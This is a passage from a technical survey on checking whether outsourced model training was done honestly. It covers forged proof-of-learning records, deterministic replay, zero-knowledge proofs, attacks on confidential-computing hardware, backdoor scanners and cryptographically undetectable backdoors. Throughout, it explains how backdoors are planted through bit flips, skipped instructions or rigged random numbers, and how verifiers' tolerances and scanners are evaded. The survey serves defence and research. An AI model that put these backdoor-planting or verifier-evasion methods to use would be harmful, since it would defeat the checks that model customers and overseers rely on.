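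Many large runs also give each worker only some of the model's layers. A dishonest worker can then corrupt the activations it passes on, which a rule for combining gradients doesn't check. *SENTINEL* (2026) adds integrity checks at each stage of such a pipeline, and *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) uses watermarks against dishonest workers in language-model training.

### Repeating the job with another provider

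If one company runs all the workers, comparing their results proves little. Khalid and colleagues suggested outsourcing the same training to several cloud providers and comparing the resulting models. They also suggested holding back part of the data and retraining the delivered model on it locally, which might overwrite any tampering. They tested neither idea, and the experiments on language-model agents described earlier showed that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data.

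Honest providers with different GPUs rarely produce exactly the same weights, because the GPUs add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds back to 1.00, and adding 0.004 again changes nothing. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Training repeats such sums so often that the differences between two honest runs grow. A verifier must either accept small differences or eliminate them.

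### Why accepting small differences fails

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) lets a verifier check a training record by replaying parts of it, and tolerates small differences in the results. The provider saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which examples it used, with signatures of the data and the training settings. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks a fixed number of the largest changes between checkpoints and replays the training steps that produced them. It accepts the record if every replay ends within a set distance of the provider's next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues reasoned that a forger would have to make unusually large jumps somewhere, so checking the largest changes would expose a forgery with little computation.

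Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) claimed to forge such records with less work than training takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with loose settings, which the verifier could tighten. They then presented two stronger attacks. Their group included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning.

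In the simpler attack, the forger does no training, but draws a straight line from random starting weights to the finished model and presents points along it as checkpoints. For example, a single weight might move from 0 to 10 over 1,000 checkpoints, or 0.01 at a time. The forger claims to have used a learning rate close to zero, so the verifier's replay hardly moves the weight and misses the next checkpoint by only about 0.01. If the verifier accepts differences of 0.05, the forgery passes, even if the verifier replays every stretch between checkpoints.

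The other attack exploits how the verifier chooses which stretches of training to check. The forger includes five genuine, deliberately large updates in each pass through the data and invents the rest. A verifier that checks the five largest updates in each pass therefore checks only the genuine ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove the method secure.

Both attacks fake the work of training, but an attacker could also use the verifier's tolerance to hide a backdoor. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, independently trained copies of a small image model were about 71 apart, and the verifier accepted differences of up to 0.8% of a reference distance of this kind, or roughly 0.57. Changing 49 weights by 0.06 each, as a DeepVenom-style attack might, would move the model by 0.42, which is within that tolerance.

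### Making the replay match exactly

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) instead removes the differences between GPUs' results. The provider computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to 32 bits. This removes most differences, because they affect only the last few digits. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly between two 32-bit numbers, since one GPU may round up and the other down. The provider therefore logs how it rounded such values, and an auditor who repeats the training rounds them the same way.

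With this log, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights when training an image model with 23 million weights from scratch and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 40 gigabytes for one pass through a small collection of Shakespeare. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices at each step, but nobody knew in advance which ones.

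A dishonest provider could try different rounding choices and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to future work. Speed is a bigger obstacle for large models. Their training runs multiply in 16 bits or fewer, which GPUs do many times faster than 64-bit arithmetic.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes GPUs perform every sum in the same order, so no log is required. Its library works at the model's own 32-bit precision. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer with the library on an A100 GPU, and 374% longer on the older T4. The library currently reproduces results only for runs on a single GPU. Most of the paper's authors work at Gensyn, which is building a network for training on other people's machines.

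When results match exactly, two providers are enough, as long as one is honest. *Verde* settles a disagreement in these steps:

1. Both providers send the referee hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ.
2. The providers repeat the stretch before it and send hashes at shorter intervals, until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step.
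3. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee computes that operation and rejects the provider with the wrong answer.

The customer can be the referee, because running a single operation takes far less computing power than running the whole model. A provider that saves 20 checkpoints at each level of the search repeats at most about 5% of the training during a dispute. But if two providers collude to report the same wrong result, nothing triggers a dispute. Providers who rent machines in the same data centre may not be independent.

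Exact comparison also catches accidental hardware errors. At ByteDance's rate of one SDC incident per 1.9 million GPU hours, a run as long as Llama 3's would have about 11 incidents. If two honest providers each performed such a run, their results would almost certainly differ, and the referee would reject the provider whose hardware made the first error. The contract would have to treat an isolated wrong operation differently from fraud, or providers would pay penalties for defects they couldn't see.

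### How many random checks are enough?

Replaying the whole run at least doubles the computing bill, so a customer might check only a sample. Suppose the customer replays each segment of the run with a probability of 5%. If the provider tampered with k segments, the chance of replaying at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^k:

| Segments with tampering | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
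| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Attacks that depend on many small interventions are therefore easy to catch. FooBaR and DeepBaR disturb training on a large share of one class's images, and the altered loss code described earlier affects at least a tenth of the batches. Unless the attacker confines the interventions to a few segments, a 5% sample will almost certainly include some of them.

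If the customer replays a random 5% of the run, an attacker who edits the weights once has a 95% chance of escaping. To catch a single edit with a probability of 95%, the customer would have to replay 95% of the run. DeepVenom is easier to catch because it needs one large round of bit flips and then a few small ones. If these fall in five segments, the customer has a 23% chance of catching at least one. Random checks still deter a provider with a reputation to lose, since a provider that makes a single edit in each of 20 jobs has a 64% chance of being caught.

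These figures assume that replay is exact, that the segments are chosen at random, and that the provider learns which ones only after handing over its checkpoint hashes. The customer must also confirm that each segment starts from the exact weights the previous one ended with. Otherwise the provider could edit the model between segments, and even replaying every segment would miss the change. Finally, the customer has to replay with the reviewed code and data, not the provider's copies.

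### Mathematical proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The provider turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without needing a second provider or an auditor who sees private data.

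Producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself, according to Arun and colleagues. At that ratio, proving the Llama 3 training run would take about 200 billion GPU hours. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than use of the finished model because training is long, involves randomness and carries its state from step to step.

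The largest networks for which these sources report proofs of complete training steps have about 10 million weights:

| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | one pass of logistic regression, a model without hidden layers, over 262,144 examples | 72 seconds or more |
| Kaizen, 2024 | one step of a reduced VGG-11 with 10 million weights, on 16 images | 15 or 22 minutes |
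| zkDL | one step of an 8-layer network with 10 million weights, on 64 examples | under 1 second |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | one step of LoRA fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) | 17 or 31 seconds |

Srivastava and colleagues quote the Kaizen figure as 22 minutes, while Arun and colleagues quote it as 15. The zkDL result, reported in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), shows how much the network's design and the use of a GPU can matter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) saves work by proving only the updates to LoRA's small set of additional weights. Proving 10,000 steps at 17 seconds each would still take almost two days, but a laptop can check a combined proof of all of them in about 0.13 seconds.

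Proofs for larger models often cover something easier than the training itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical to prove the training of large language models step by step, and proves only the loss that the finished model achieves on test texts. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the provider can't adjust the model to suit them. The paper reports 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but this covers only the main operations, on texts of 512 tokens. A backdoored model could still pass, because the auditor doesn't know which trigger to include in the test.

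### Training inside protected hardware

Confidential computing is the only one of these approaches that cloud providers already sell for large models. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the administrator can't read or change. On a server with Nvidia's H100, the processor encrypts the program's data in main memory, and the processor and GPU encrypt what they send each other. The GPU's memory is not encrypted, but the hardware blocks outside access to it.

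Before sending any data, the customer asks for an attestation. The hardware hashes its firmware and the software it has loaded, and signs the hashes with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If they match, the customer knows which code is running and that the protection is on.

Protection slows training more when the GPUs communicate more. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues trained models on four protected GPUs. A training step took eight times as long on average as without protection, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case, because the GPUs had to encrypt and authenticate every exchange of gradients. Nvidia claims that its later Blackwell GPUs also protect the links between GPUs and run at nearly full speed.

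The protection is weakest against someone who can open the machine, as a dishonest operator can. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, uses a device costing under $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The traffic was encrypted, but its patterns revealed the attestation key of a fully updated Intel server. With that key, the researchers could make unprotected work on an Nvidia GPU look protected. Battering RAM, published a few weeks earlier, used a $50 device to break the protections of Intel and AMD processors with DDR4 memory. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

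An attestation key stolen from one machine can undermine trust in others. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all their guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even a single GPU, because the attacker can then sign false statements about what is running. A customer can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from particular machines in a physically secure building, but must then trust whoever guards it.

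A genuine attestation identifies the code that is running, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is right or that the code is harmless. A defective multiplier can still corrupt the model inside an attested GPU. If the customer approved a training script with a backdoor in its loss function, the attestation will confirm that this script is running without revealing the backdoor. The customer still needs the hardware checks and code reviews described earlier.

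### Comparing the options

Replay and mathematical proofs do catch wrong arithmetic, but like attestation they take the agreed program and data as given. The costs below come from small experiments unless they follow directly from the method:

| Who may be dishonest | Protection | Trust still required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the workers | Median, trimmed mean or MultiKrum | The machine that combines the gradients, and honest workers with similar data | Collecting every worker's gradient separately |
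| The operator | Proof-of-Learning | That the operator doesn't use the known forgeries | Saved checkpoints and a few replayed stretches |
| The operator | Full replay with logged rounding | One honest auditor, who sees the data and weights | About 2.5 to 3.1 times ordinary training in total |
| All but one of the providers | Refereed replay (*Verde*) | One honest provider | About 3.3 times ordinary training with two providers, for a billion weights on an A100 |
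| An operator who tampers with many segments | Random replay of 5% of segments | An honest verifier and an unpredictable choice | 5% more computing, plus the cost of exact reproducibility |
| The operator and every other provider | Zero-knowledge proof of each step | The cryptography | At least 10,000 times ordinary training, by the estimate of Arun and colleagues |
| An operator who doesn't open the machine | Confidential computing | The chip makers and the secrecy of their keys | About 8 times as long on four H100s |

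## Can a finished model be checked for damage done in training?

Someone who receives a finished model can test it on new examples, inspect its weights, search it for hidden triggers or train it a little further. These checks can find a general loss of quality and some backdoors, but they can't rule out a backdoor. For some kinds of model, there is a mathematical proof that no practical inspection can.

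### What ordinary tests show

The usual check is to run the model on held-out data, which is a set of examples not used in training. If a faulty GPU left the loss too high, the model does worse on this data than it should, but the tester can't detect this without knowing how well it should have done. A customer who ordered one model has no copy trained without faults to compare it with, and might well accept a model that is one percentage point worse than it could have been.

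Small differences in accuracy are also hard to distinguish from sampling error. For a model that classifies about 80% of 10,000 test images correctly, that error is about 0.4 percentage points. The DeepVenom attack, which flips bits in the weights during fine-tuning, lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than that, from 80.3% to 80.2%.

Held-out data almost never contains the attacker's trigger. If a trigger occurred naturally in one image in a million, a test set of 10,000 images would have a 1% chance of including it. Even if it did, the tester would see only one more wrong answer among many.

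Inspecting the weights rarely reveals accidental damage either. At a learning rate of 0.0005, one huge wrong gradient under AdamW shifts a weight by about 0.015, which would not stand out among ordinary weights.

### Tests for backdoors made by skipped instructions

The FooBaR attack silences some neurons while the network trains on one class. The trained network then assigns an input to that class whenever the input silences the same neurons. To check for such a backdoor, Breier and colleagues suggest that the defender assume certain neurons were faulted, construct a dozen images that silence them, as the attacker would, and run the model on these images. If the model puts a large share of them in one class with high confidence, the defender should suspect a backdoor and retrain. Constructing the images took less than an hour on a laptop.

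The share of images assigned to one class is a poor signal of damage by itself. Faulted models with 25 or more silenced neurons put at least 60% of the images in the target class. But a clean model put 67% of its images in one class when Breier and colleagues assumed 89 faulted neurons, and 100% when they assumed 128. If all 128 neurons in the layer output 0, the rest of the network receives the same input for every image, so it must give the same answer.

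The test therefore depends on confidence. The clean model's mean confidence was at most 0.30, while successful images on a faulted convolutional network averaged 0.95 to 0.97. Most of the clean figures are implausibly low, as noted earlier, so a defender shouldn't adopt 0.30 as a limit without measuring clean models of the same design. Breier and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

The defender also has to guess the right layer and neurons, and there are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose 25 neurons out of 128. A defender who assumes that the attacker silenced the whole layer does not have to choose neurons. With the model's code, that defender could then skip the images, set the layer's output to zero directly and read the model's confidence. This would take one short calculation per layer, but the method would need testing on clean models, because some of them may also be confident when a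 layer is silent.

DeepBaR, which describes an attack that forces a whole layer's outputs to zero, tested retraining instead. One VGG-19 network was trained further on 1,000 altered photos that exploited its backdoor, mixed with 34,745 ordinary training photos, to teach it to classify the altered ones correctly. Retraining reduced the attack success rate to about 5.3% on a set of about 3,000 altered photos.

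This was a preliminary experiment on one network with one target class. The team knew which layer they had faulted, but a real defender would have to make altered photos for every layer that an attacker might have chosen. The team also doesn't report a comparison with retraining on ordinary photos alone, so the altered photos may not have caused the improvement. It is also unclear whether an attacker who obtained the retrained weights could make new photos that work.

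### Does more clean training remove a backdoor?

Breier and colleagues expect, but didn't test, that FooBaR will stop working if the victim retrains the network without faults, because the weights change and the attacker's images no longer silence the right neurons. An attacker who can read the new weights could construct new images, which would work if the later layers still link the silencing of those neurons to the target class. Retraining without faults may not break that link, because it rarely silences all those neurons at once.

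Experiments on flipped weights are less encouraging. After the DeepVenom attack, Cai and colleagues gave two models 50% more fine-tuning on clean data, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 1.3%. In their work on WBP, the related attack that doesn't need the victim's data, they fine-tuned four networks for ten times the usual number of steps, and the backdoors still worked 97.5% of the time on average. Converting the weights of one of these networks to 8-bit numbers, a common way to make a finished model faster, changed the success rate by less than 0.1%.

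These tests kept the victim's original training settings. Higher learning rates weakened both attacks in some earlier experiments, so a defender might do better by retraining at a higher rate, though this could lower the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Comparing the weights with the original model

A customer who fine-tunes a public model can also compare the result with the original. The bit flips in DeepVenom and WBP double or halve large weights, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely does, so a large weight that has changed that much is suspicious. The customer could list such weights, restore their original values and check whether the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who expected this comparison could instead flip bits in smaller weights, which fine-tuning sometimes doubles.

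Cai and colleagues tested a cruder version against DeepVenom. They limited every weight to the range of values found in the same layer of the public model. The table shows what happened when the attacker didn't know about the limit and when the attacker planned around it:

| Network | Success, attacker unaware | Success, attacker prepared | Flips needed by the prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
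| VGG-16 | 17.7% | 91.3% | 52 instead of 19 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.7% | 92.2% | 46 instead of 15 |

The limit made the attack more work but didn't stop it. For WBP, Cai and colleagues simulated locking the 1,000 most sensitive weights so that flips in them had no lasting effect. Success fell to 3.9% on ResNet-18 and 1.8% on DenseNet-121, but it fell by only about 30% on VGG-16 and EfficientNet. This defence has to be in place during training, so it doesn't help with a model that has already been delivered.

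### How backdoor scanners work

General scanners don't assume a particular attack. Most use one of three approaches.

Trigger reconstruction searches for a small change that makes the model assign many inputs to the same class. In a traffic-sign classifier, a class would be suspicious if it required changing only a few pixels while most others required a patch covering a third of the image. The scanner Neural Cleanse works this way, and K-Arm saves time by concentrating the search on the most promising classes.

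Analysis of internal activations can show whether the examples of one class form two groups inside the network. If an attacker labelled some images of stickered speed-limit signs as stop signs, those images may produce different activations from images of real stop signs. The analysis needs some of the attacker's examples to reveal the second group. A fault attack leaves the stored training data clean, so running that data through the finished model shows no second group.

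Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, since these may respond only to the trigger, and further training then repairs any loss of accuracy. In FooBaR, the trigger is instead the absence of activity in the faulted neurons. Pruning them would make them inactive for every image and might cause the model to assign ordinary images to the attacker's class, but the resulting drop in accuracy would be easy to notice.

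Cai and colleagues ran two of these scanners on models that WBP had backdoored. Neural Cleanse detected 7.1% of the backdoors in models based on VGG-16. Their explanation is that it looks for a trigger tied to one class, whereas WBP has no chosen class. That can't be the whole reason, because in each of the four models that they gave to K-Arm, the trigger did send images to a single class. K-Arm flagged three of the four, but it described the backdoor wrongly:

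| Network | Flagged by K-Arm | Misclassification K-Arm found | What the trigger really did |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | yes | class 6 to class 5 | all classes to 38 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | class 17 to class 14 | all classes to 16 |
| DenseNet-121 | yes | class 5 to class 2 | all classes to 2 |
| EfficientNet | no | none | all classes to 21 |

DenseNet-121 was the only model for which K-Arm found even the right target class. Two classes of traffic sign may look so alike that a small patch makes any model classify one as the other, so K-Arm might have flagged clean models too. Cai and colleagues don't report its false positive rate.

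A scanner's detection rate means little without knowing how common backdoored models are. Suppose a scanner catches 75% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, it would raise 75 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The same scanner would be more useful to a customer with a specific reason to distrust a supplier, because a larger share of the alarms would be real.

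These results are for image classifiers and don't carry over to language models. A scanner can adjust a pixel gradually and see whether the model's answer moves in the right direction, but a word is either present or absent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. A trigger can also be a writing style or a type of sentence, and then there is no fixed string to find.

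### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether better scanners could ever solve the problem. In their example, a bank pays a provider to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The provider keeps a secret key that shows how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the provider's model from an honestly trained one. (Efficient means that the running time doesn't explode as the model grows.)

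One of their constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. In outline, the provider adds a check to the model that treats part of the input as a message and some barely noticeable details as its signature. In a photo, these details could be the last bit of each pixel's red, green and blue values. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. A signature needs only a few hundred bits, and a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these last bits.

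A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which this model differs from the original. Even a tester who has seen some of the attacker's inputs can't make a new one. This guarantee applies only to testers who send inputs and read the answers. Someone who can examine the network itself might notice the signature check.

The other type of construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple learning method called random Fourier features, which computes a score for an input x:

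score = a₁cos(ω₁·x + b₁) + a₂cos(ω₂·x + b₂) + …

The answer is yes if the score is positive. The ω and b values are random and fixed, and training sets only the a values. A dishonest provider picks a secret direction s and draws ω values that look random but always make ω·s close to an odd multiple of π. Adding s to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, suppose the score is 2cos(0.5) − cos(1.2), or about 1.39. If adding s raises the first angle by π and the second by 3π, the score becomes −1.39 and the answer changes from yes to no.

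The provider follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers. To detect the change, a checker must find a faint regularity along one unknown direction among a huge number of possible ones. Cryptographers call this problem continuous learning with errors. No efficient algorithm can solve it if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another, in a large random graph.

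These assumptions are unproven but widely believed. If they hold, no scanner, existing or future, can reliably find these backdoors in a reasonable time. A clean scan therefore can't replace trust in the party that trained the model.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist, but it does not show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. Its strongest version covers models with a random layer that training never changes, whereas training changes every layer of an ordinary deep network. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. FooBaR, DeepBaR, DeepVenom and WBP come with no proof of undetectability, so a good scanner may find them.

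*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot teach a model a secret rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker labels a set of examples by it and trains the model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model responds only to triggers, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

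The defender's copy is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and responds to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's overall error rate is at most

ε₁ × (share of triggers) + ε₀ × (share of other inputs)

With ε₁ = 4%, ε₀ = 1% and equal numbers of both kinds of input, that is 2.5%.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

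The defender needs a representative set of triggers, which may be hard to get. The model's weights don't provide one, and a defender may get one only from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or after an attack. Kaneko also used labels from an existing trigger-reconstruction method. These were good enough for moderately complex rules, but the defender needed more examples as the rules became more complex. The result is about reconstructing the rule of a known backdoor, so it doesn't show how to find out whether a model has one.

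The proof excludes attackers who change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It therefore does not cover bit flips like DeepVenom's or the skipped instructions in FooBaR and DeepBaR, which affect training without changing any label. Its argument may well apply to the altered loss code described earlier, which is closer to poisoning because it trains the model on relabelled copies of the images.

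### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input before it reaches the model. In the signature example, noise that scrambles the last bit of each pixel also destroys the signature. But the noise must be larger than the attacker's change to the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. Enough noise to stop that attacker may ruin the model's ordinary answers. More training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive it, but they leave open whether backdoors hidden in random numbers can.

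Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan returned in 2025 to the problem of removing a backdoor without first detecting it. In a simple case, the right answers are known to be proportional to the input, and a model returns three times any number except 7, where a backdoor gives a wrong answer. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the model about 27 and 20. The answers are 81 and 60, and their difference is 21, which is right. The attacker can't prepare for this because the random number changes each time. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for photos or ordinary text, so the method doesn't transfer directly to image classifiers or language models.

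The safest way to deal with backdoors hidden in the random numbers is to act before training. Replaying the run from the provider's own starting weights would reproduce the backdoored model exactly, so it would not reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore propose that the customer supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

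## How does protecting training differ from protecting inference?

Protecting training differs from protecting inference mostly because training changes the model's weights. Inference means using a finished model, for example to classify images or answer questions. The weights stay the same, so an operator can record the correct values once and compare the model with them at any time. During training, every optimiser step changes the weights, and nobody knows what the new values should be without repeating the calculation.

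### Is there a correct copy to compare with?

A single wrong bit can ruin a finished model. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped individual bits in the weights of 19 image classifiers. They estimate that 40% to 50% of the weights in a model contain a bit whose flip lowers accuracy by more than 10%. In most of the models, the worst flip lowered it by more than 90%. Flipping the top exponent bit makes almost any weight enormous. An enormous positive weight passes huge values to the later layers, but an enormous negative one usually produces a negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0, so only close to half of the weights are vulnerable. With an activation function that lets negative values through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable.

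Later attacks use bit flips to plant backdoors. OneFlip, presented in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), needs only one flip. The attacker looks for a positive weight whose exponent code has a 0 in the top bit and exactly one other 0. Flipping that other 0 gives the code 01111111, which puts the weight between 1 and 2. This substantially changes a weight of 0.3, for example, without wrecking the model. The attacker then designs a trigger that strongly activates the input to this weight. On average, the attack success rate was 99.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%.

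An operator can stop such attacks by storing a hash of the correct weights, regularly hashing the weights in memory, and reloading the model if the hashes differ. HASHTAG, a 2021 method cited in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), uses hash signatures to detect fault attacks while a model runs. The check has to read the copy in memory because the flips in an attack like *ROBBIN* never reach the file on disk. An auditor who reloads the model before inspecting it therefore erases the evidence. Reloading may also put the weights back on the same weak memory cells, so moving the model to another machine after an alarm is safer.

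A hash check would not stop the attack in *SNIFF*, which steals weights instead of changing the model's behaviour. Breier and colleagues assume that the attacker has bought a device whose model consists of public layers and a secret final layer. For each class, the final layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. The attacker flips the sign of one product, I × w, and compares the class's probability before the fault (p) with its probability after it (p′):

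w = (1/2I) × ln[ ((1 − p′)/p′) / ((1 − p)/p) ]

The attacker can calculate I from the public layers. If I is 2 and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.23, the weight is about 0.3. The fault can hit the product of I and the weight, which leaves the stored weights and their hash unchanged. Running the calculation twice and withholding the answer if the results differ would work better than checking the hash, because the attacker needs to see the wrong answer.

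A hash check also can't detect damage from training. The operator computes the reference hash after training, so if the weights already contain a backdoor, they pass the check, and reloading them restores the backdoor. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) describes an attack that spans training and inference. The attacker takes part in training and produces two models that differ by very few bits, one harmless and one malicious. The victim receives the harmless model, and the attacker later flips the differing bits in memory to turn it into the malicious one.

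| Attack | Would a hash check with reload stop it? |
|---|---|
| Single flips tested by Hong and colleagues | yes, from the next check |
| OneFlip | yes, from the next check |
| *ROBBIN* | yes, if the check reads the copy in memory |
| *SNIFF* | no |
| *One-bit Flip is All You Need* | it catches the later flip but accepts the prepared model |
| DeepVenom, FooBaR or altered loss code, all used during training | no |

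Hashing still has some use during training. A program could hash the weights after each update and check them just before the next step. This would reveal a bit that flipped in between, but not whether the update itself was correct. LoRA fine-tuning is a partial exception because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so an operator can check them against the public model throughout the run.

### How long does an error last, and does anything repair it?

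During inference, a miscalculation affects one answer, and a flipped weight can affect every answer until someone reloads the model. An error that survives training is saved in the model, so every copy has it and reloading doesn't remove it.

Inference, however, does nothing to repair a wrong weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. Each trial flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits at random. Most left the model close to normal, but in 26 of them perplexity rose above 100. The researchers examined some of these failures and found single flips that could cause the collapse on their own. A deployed model in that state would stay broken until someone reloaded it, whereas a training run might recover over the following steps.

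Training doesn't repair every error, though. Backdoors can survive it, as the DeepVenom experiments showed, and so can some errors that raise the loss. For example, some networks use ReLU6, a version of ReLU that limits each neuron's output to 6. If a flip makes one of a neuron's weights enormous, the neuron will output either 0 or 6 for almost every input. Small changes in the weight then don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and can't correct the weight. Only AdamW's weight decay still shrinks it, and with a learning rate of 0.0005 and λ = 0.1, halving the weight would take about 14,000 steps.

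### How much time and access does the attacker need?

An attacker has time to study a deployed model because its weights stay fixed, often for months. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights, has a few ordinary examples and can run a program on the same machine. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model may need less knowledge and control. Hong and colleagues simulated attackers who didn't know the model and couldn't choose where the bit flips landed, and these attackers still caused severe losses of accuracy.

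The *ROBBIN* attacker first maps the weak cells in the machine's memory, then hammers each chosen page for 500 refresh cycles. At the usual 64 milliseconds per cycle, each page takes 32 seconds, so the 18 to 130 pages that the paper reports would take about 10 to 70 minutes. A training run would change the weights many times in that period. The DeepVenom attacker had to work around this by doing a trial run of the fine-tuning and choosing bits that fine-tuning rarely changes.

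*SNIFF* depends even more on fixed weights. To copy a ten-class final layer on top of ResNet-50, the attacker has to recover 20,480 weights and ten biases, using one fault for each. That is feasible for someone who owns the device and can repeat failed attempts, but if the model were still training, the first values recovered would be out of date before the attacker had the rest.

Attacks on deployed models are still less reliable than the best results suggest, because Rowhammer also flips bits that the attacker didn't choose. *ROBBIN* tests OneFlip against a ResNet-20 on three DDR4 memory modules. On the module with the most weak cells, OneFlip succeeded only 66.7% of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2%. The *ROBBIN* method, which takes the unwanted flips into account when it chooses memory pages, succeeded about 90% of the time and kept accuracy above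 83% on all three modules. But the flips account for only part of the success. On the one module for which the paper reports this comparison, the trigger alone fooled an unaltered ResNet-20 49% of the time with 32-bit weights and 62% with 8-bit weights.

Li and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker controls training, which is one reason they attack inference instead. That is reasonable for Rowhammer attackers, but outsiders can get code onto training machines without flipping any bits, as the malicious packages described earlier did. A successful attack on training also lasts longer because it affects every copy of the model, whereas bit flips in memory affect one server until its next restart.

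### What does checking cost?

Checking fixed weights takes little extra work. An ordinary language model reads all its weights to produce each token, so hashing them once every 1,000 tokens adds about 0.1% to the weight data read, plus the work of computing the hash.

*Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that doesn't use hashing. The program stores the model's exact output for one reference image, then regularly runs the image again. If the output differs, something has changed. Each check takes one extra classification, and there are no false alarms as long as the hardware always gives the same result for the same input. But the check can miss a changed weight that doesn't affect the output for the reference image, for example because the neuron it feeds outputs 0 for that image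 either way.

Such protection takes little computation, but *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* says that hardware and system-level defences, including integrity checks during inference, are not widely used because they require changes to the infrastructure or the whole platform.

A check during training has to verify new results, which usually means repeating some of the computation. The overheads reported earlier ranged from under 1% for ByteDance's sampled checks to as much as 14% for SpareTrain's full duplication. Some of these checks can wait until a GPU is idle, but a self-driving car can't delay checks on inference because it needs the answer immediately. Duplicating inference also adds computation every time the model runs, whereas protecting training adds none once training ends.

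### Which defences carry over?

| Defence for a finished model | Does it work during training? |
|---|---|
| ECC | yes, because the memory computes new check bits whenever a value changes |
| Duplicate execution | yes, because it needs no stored answer |
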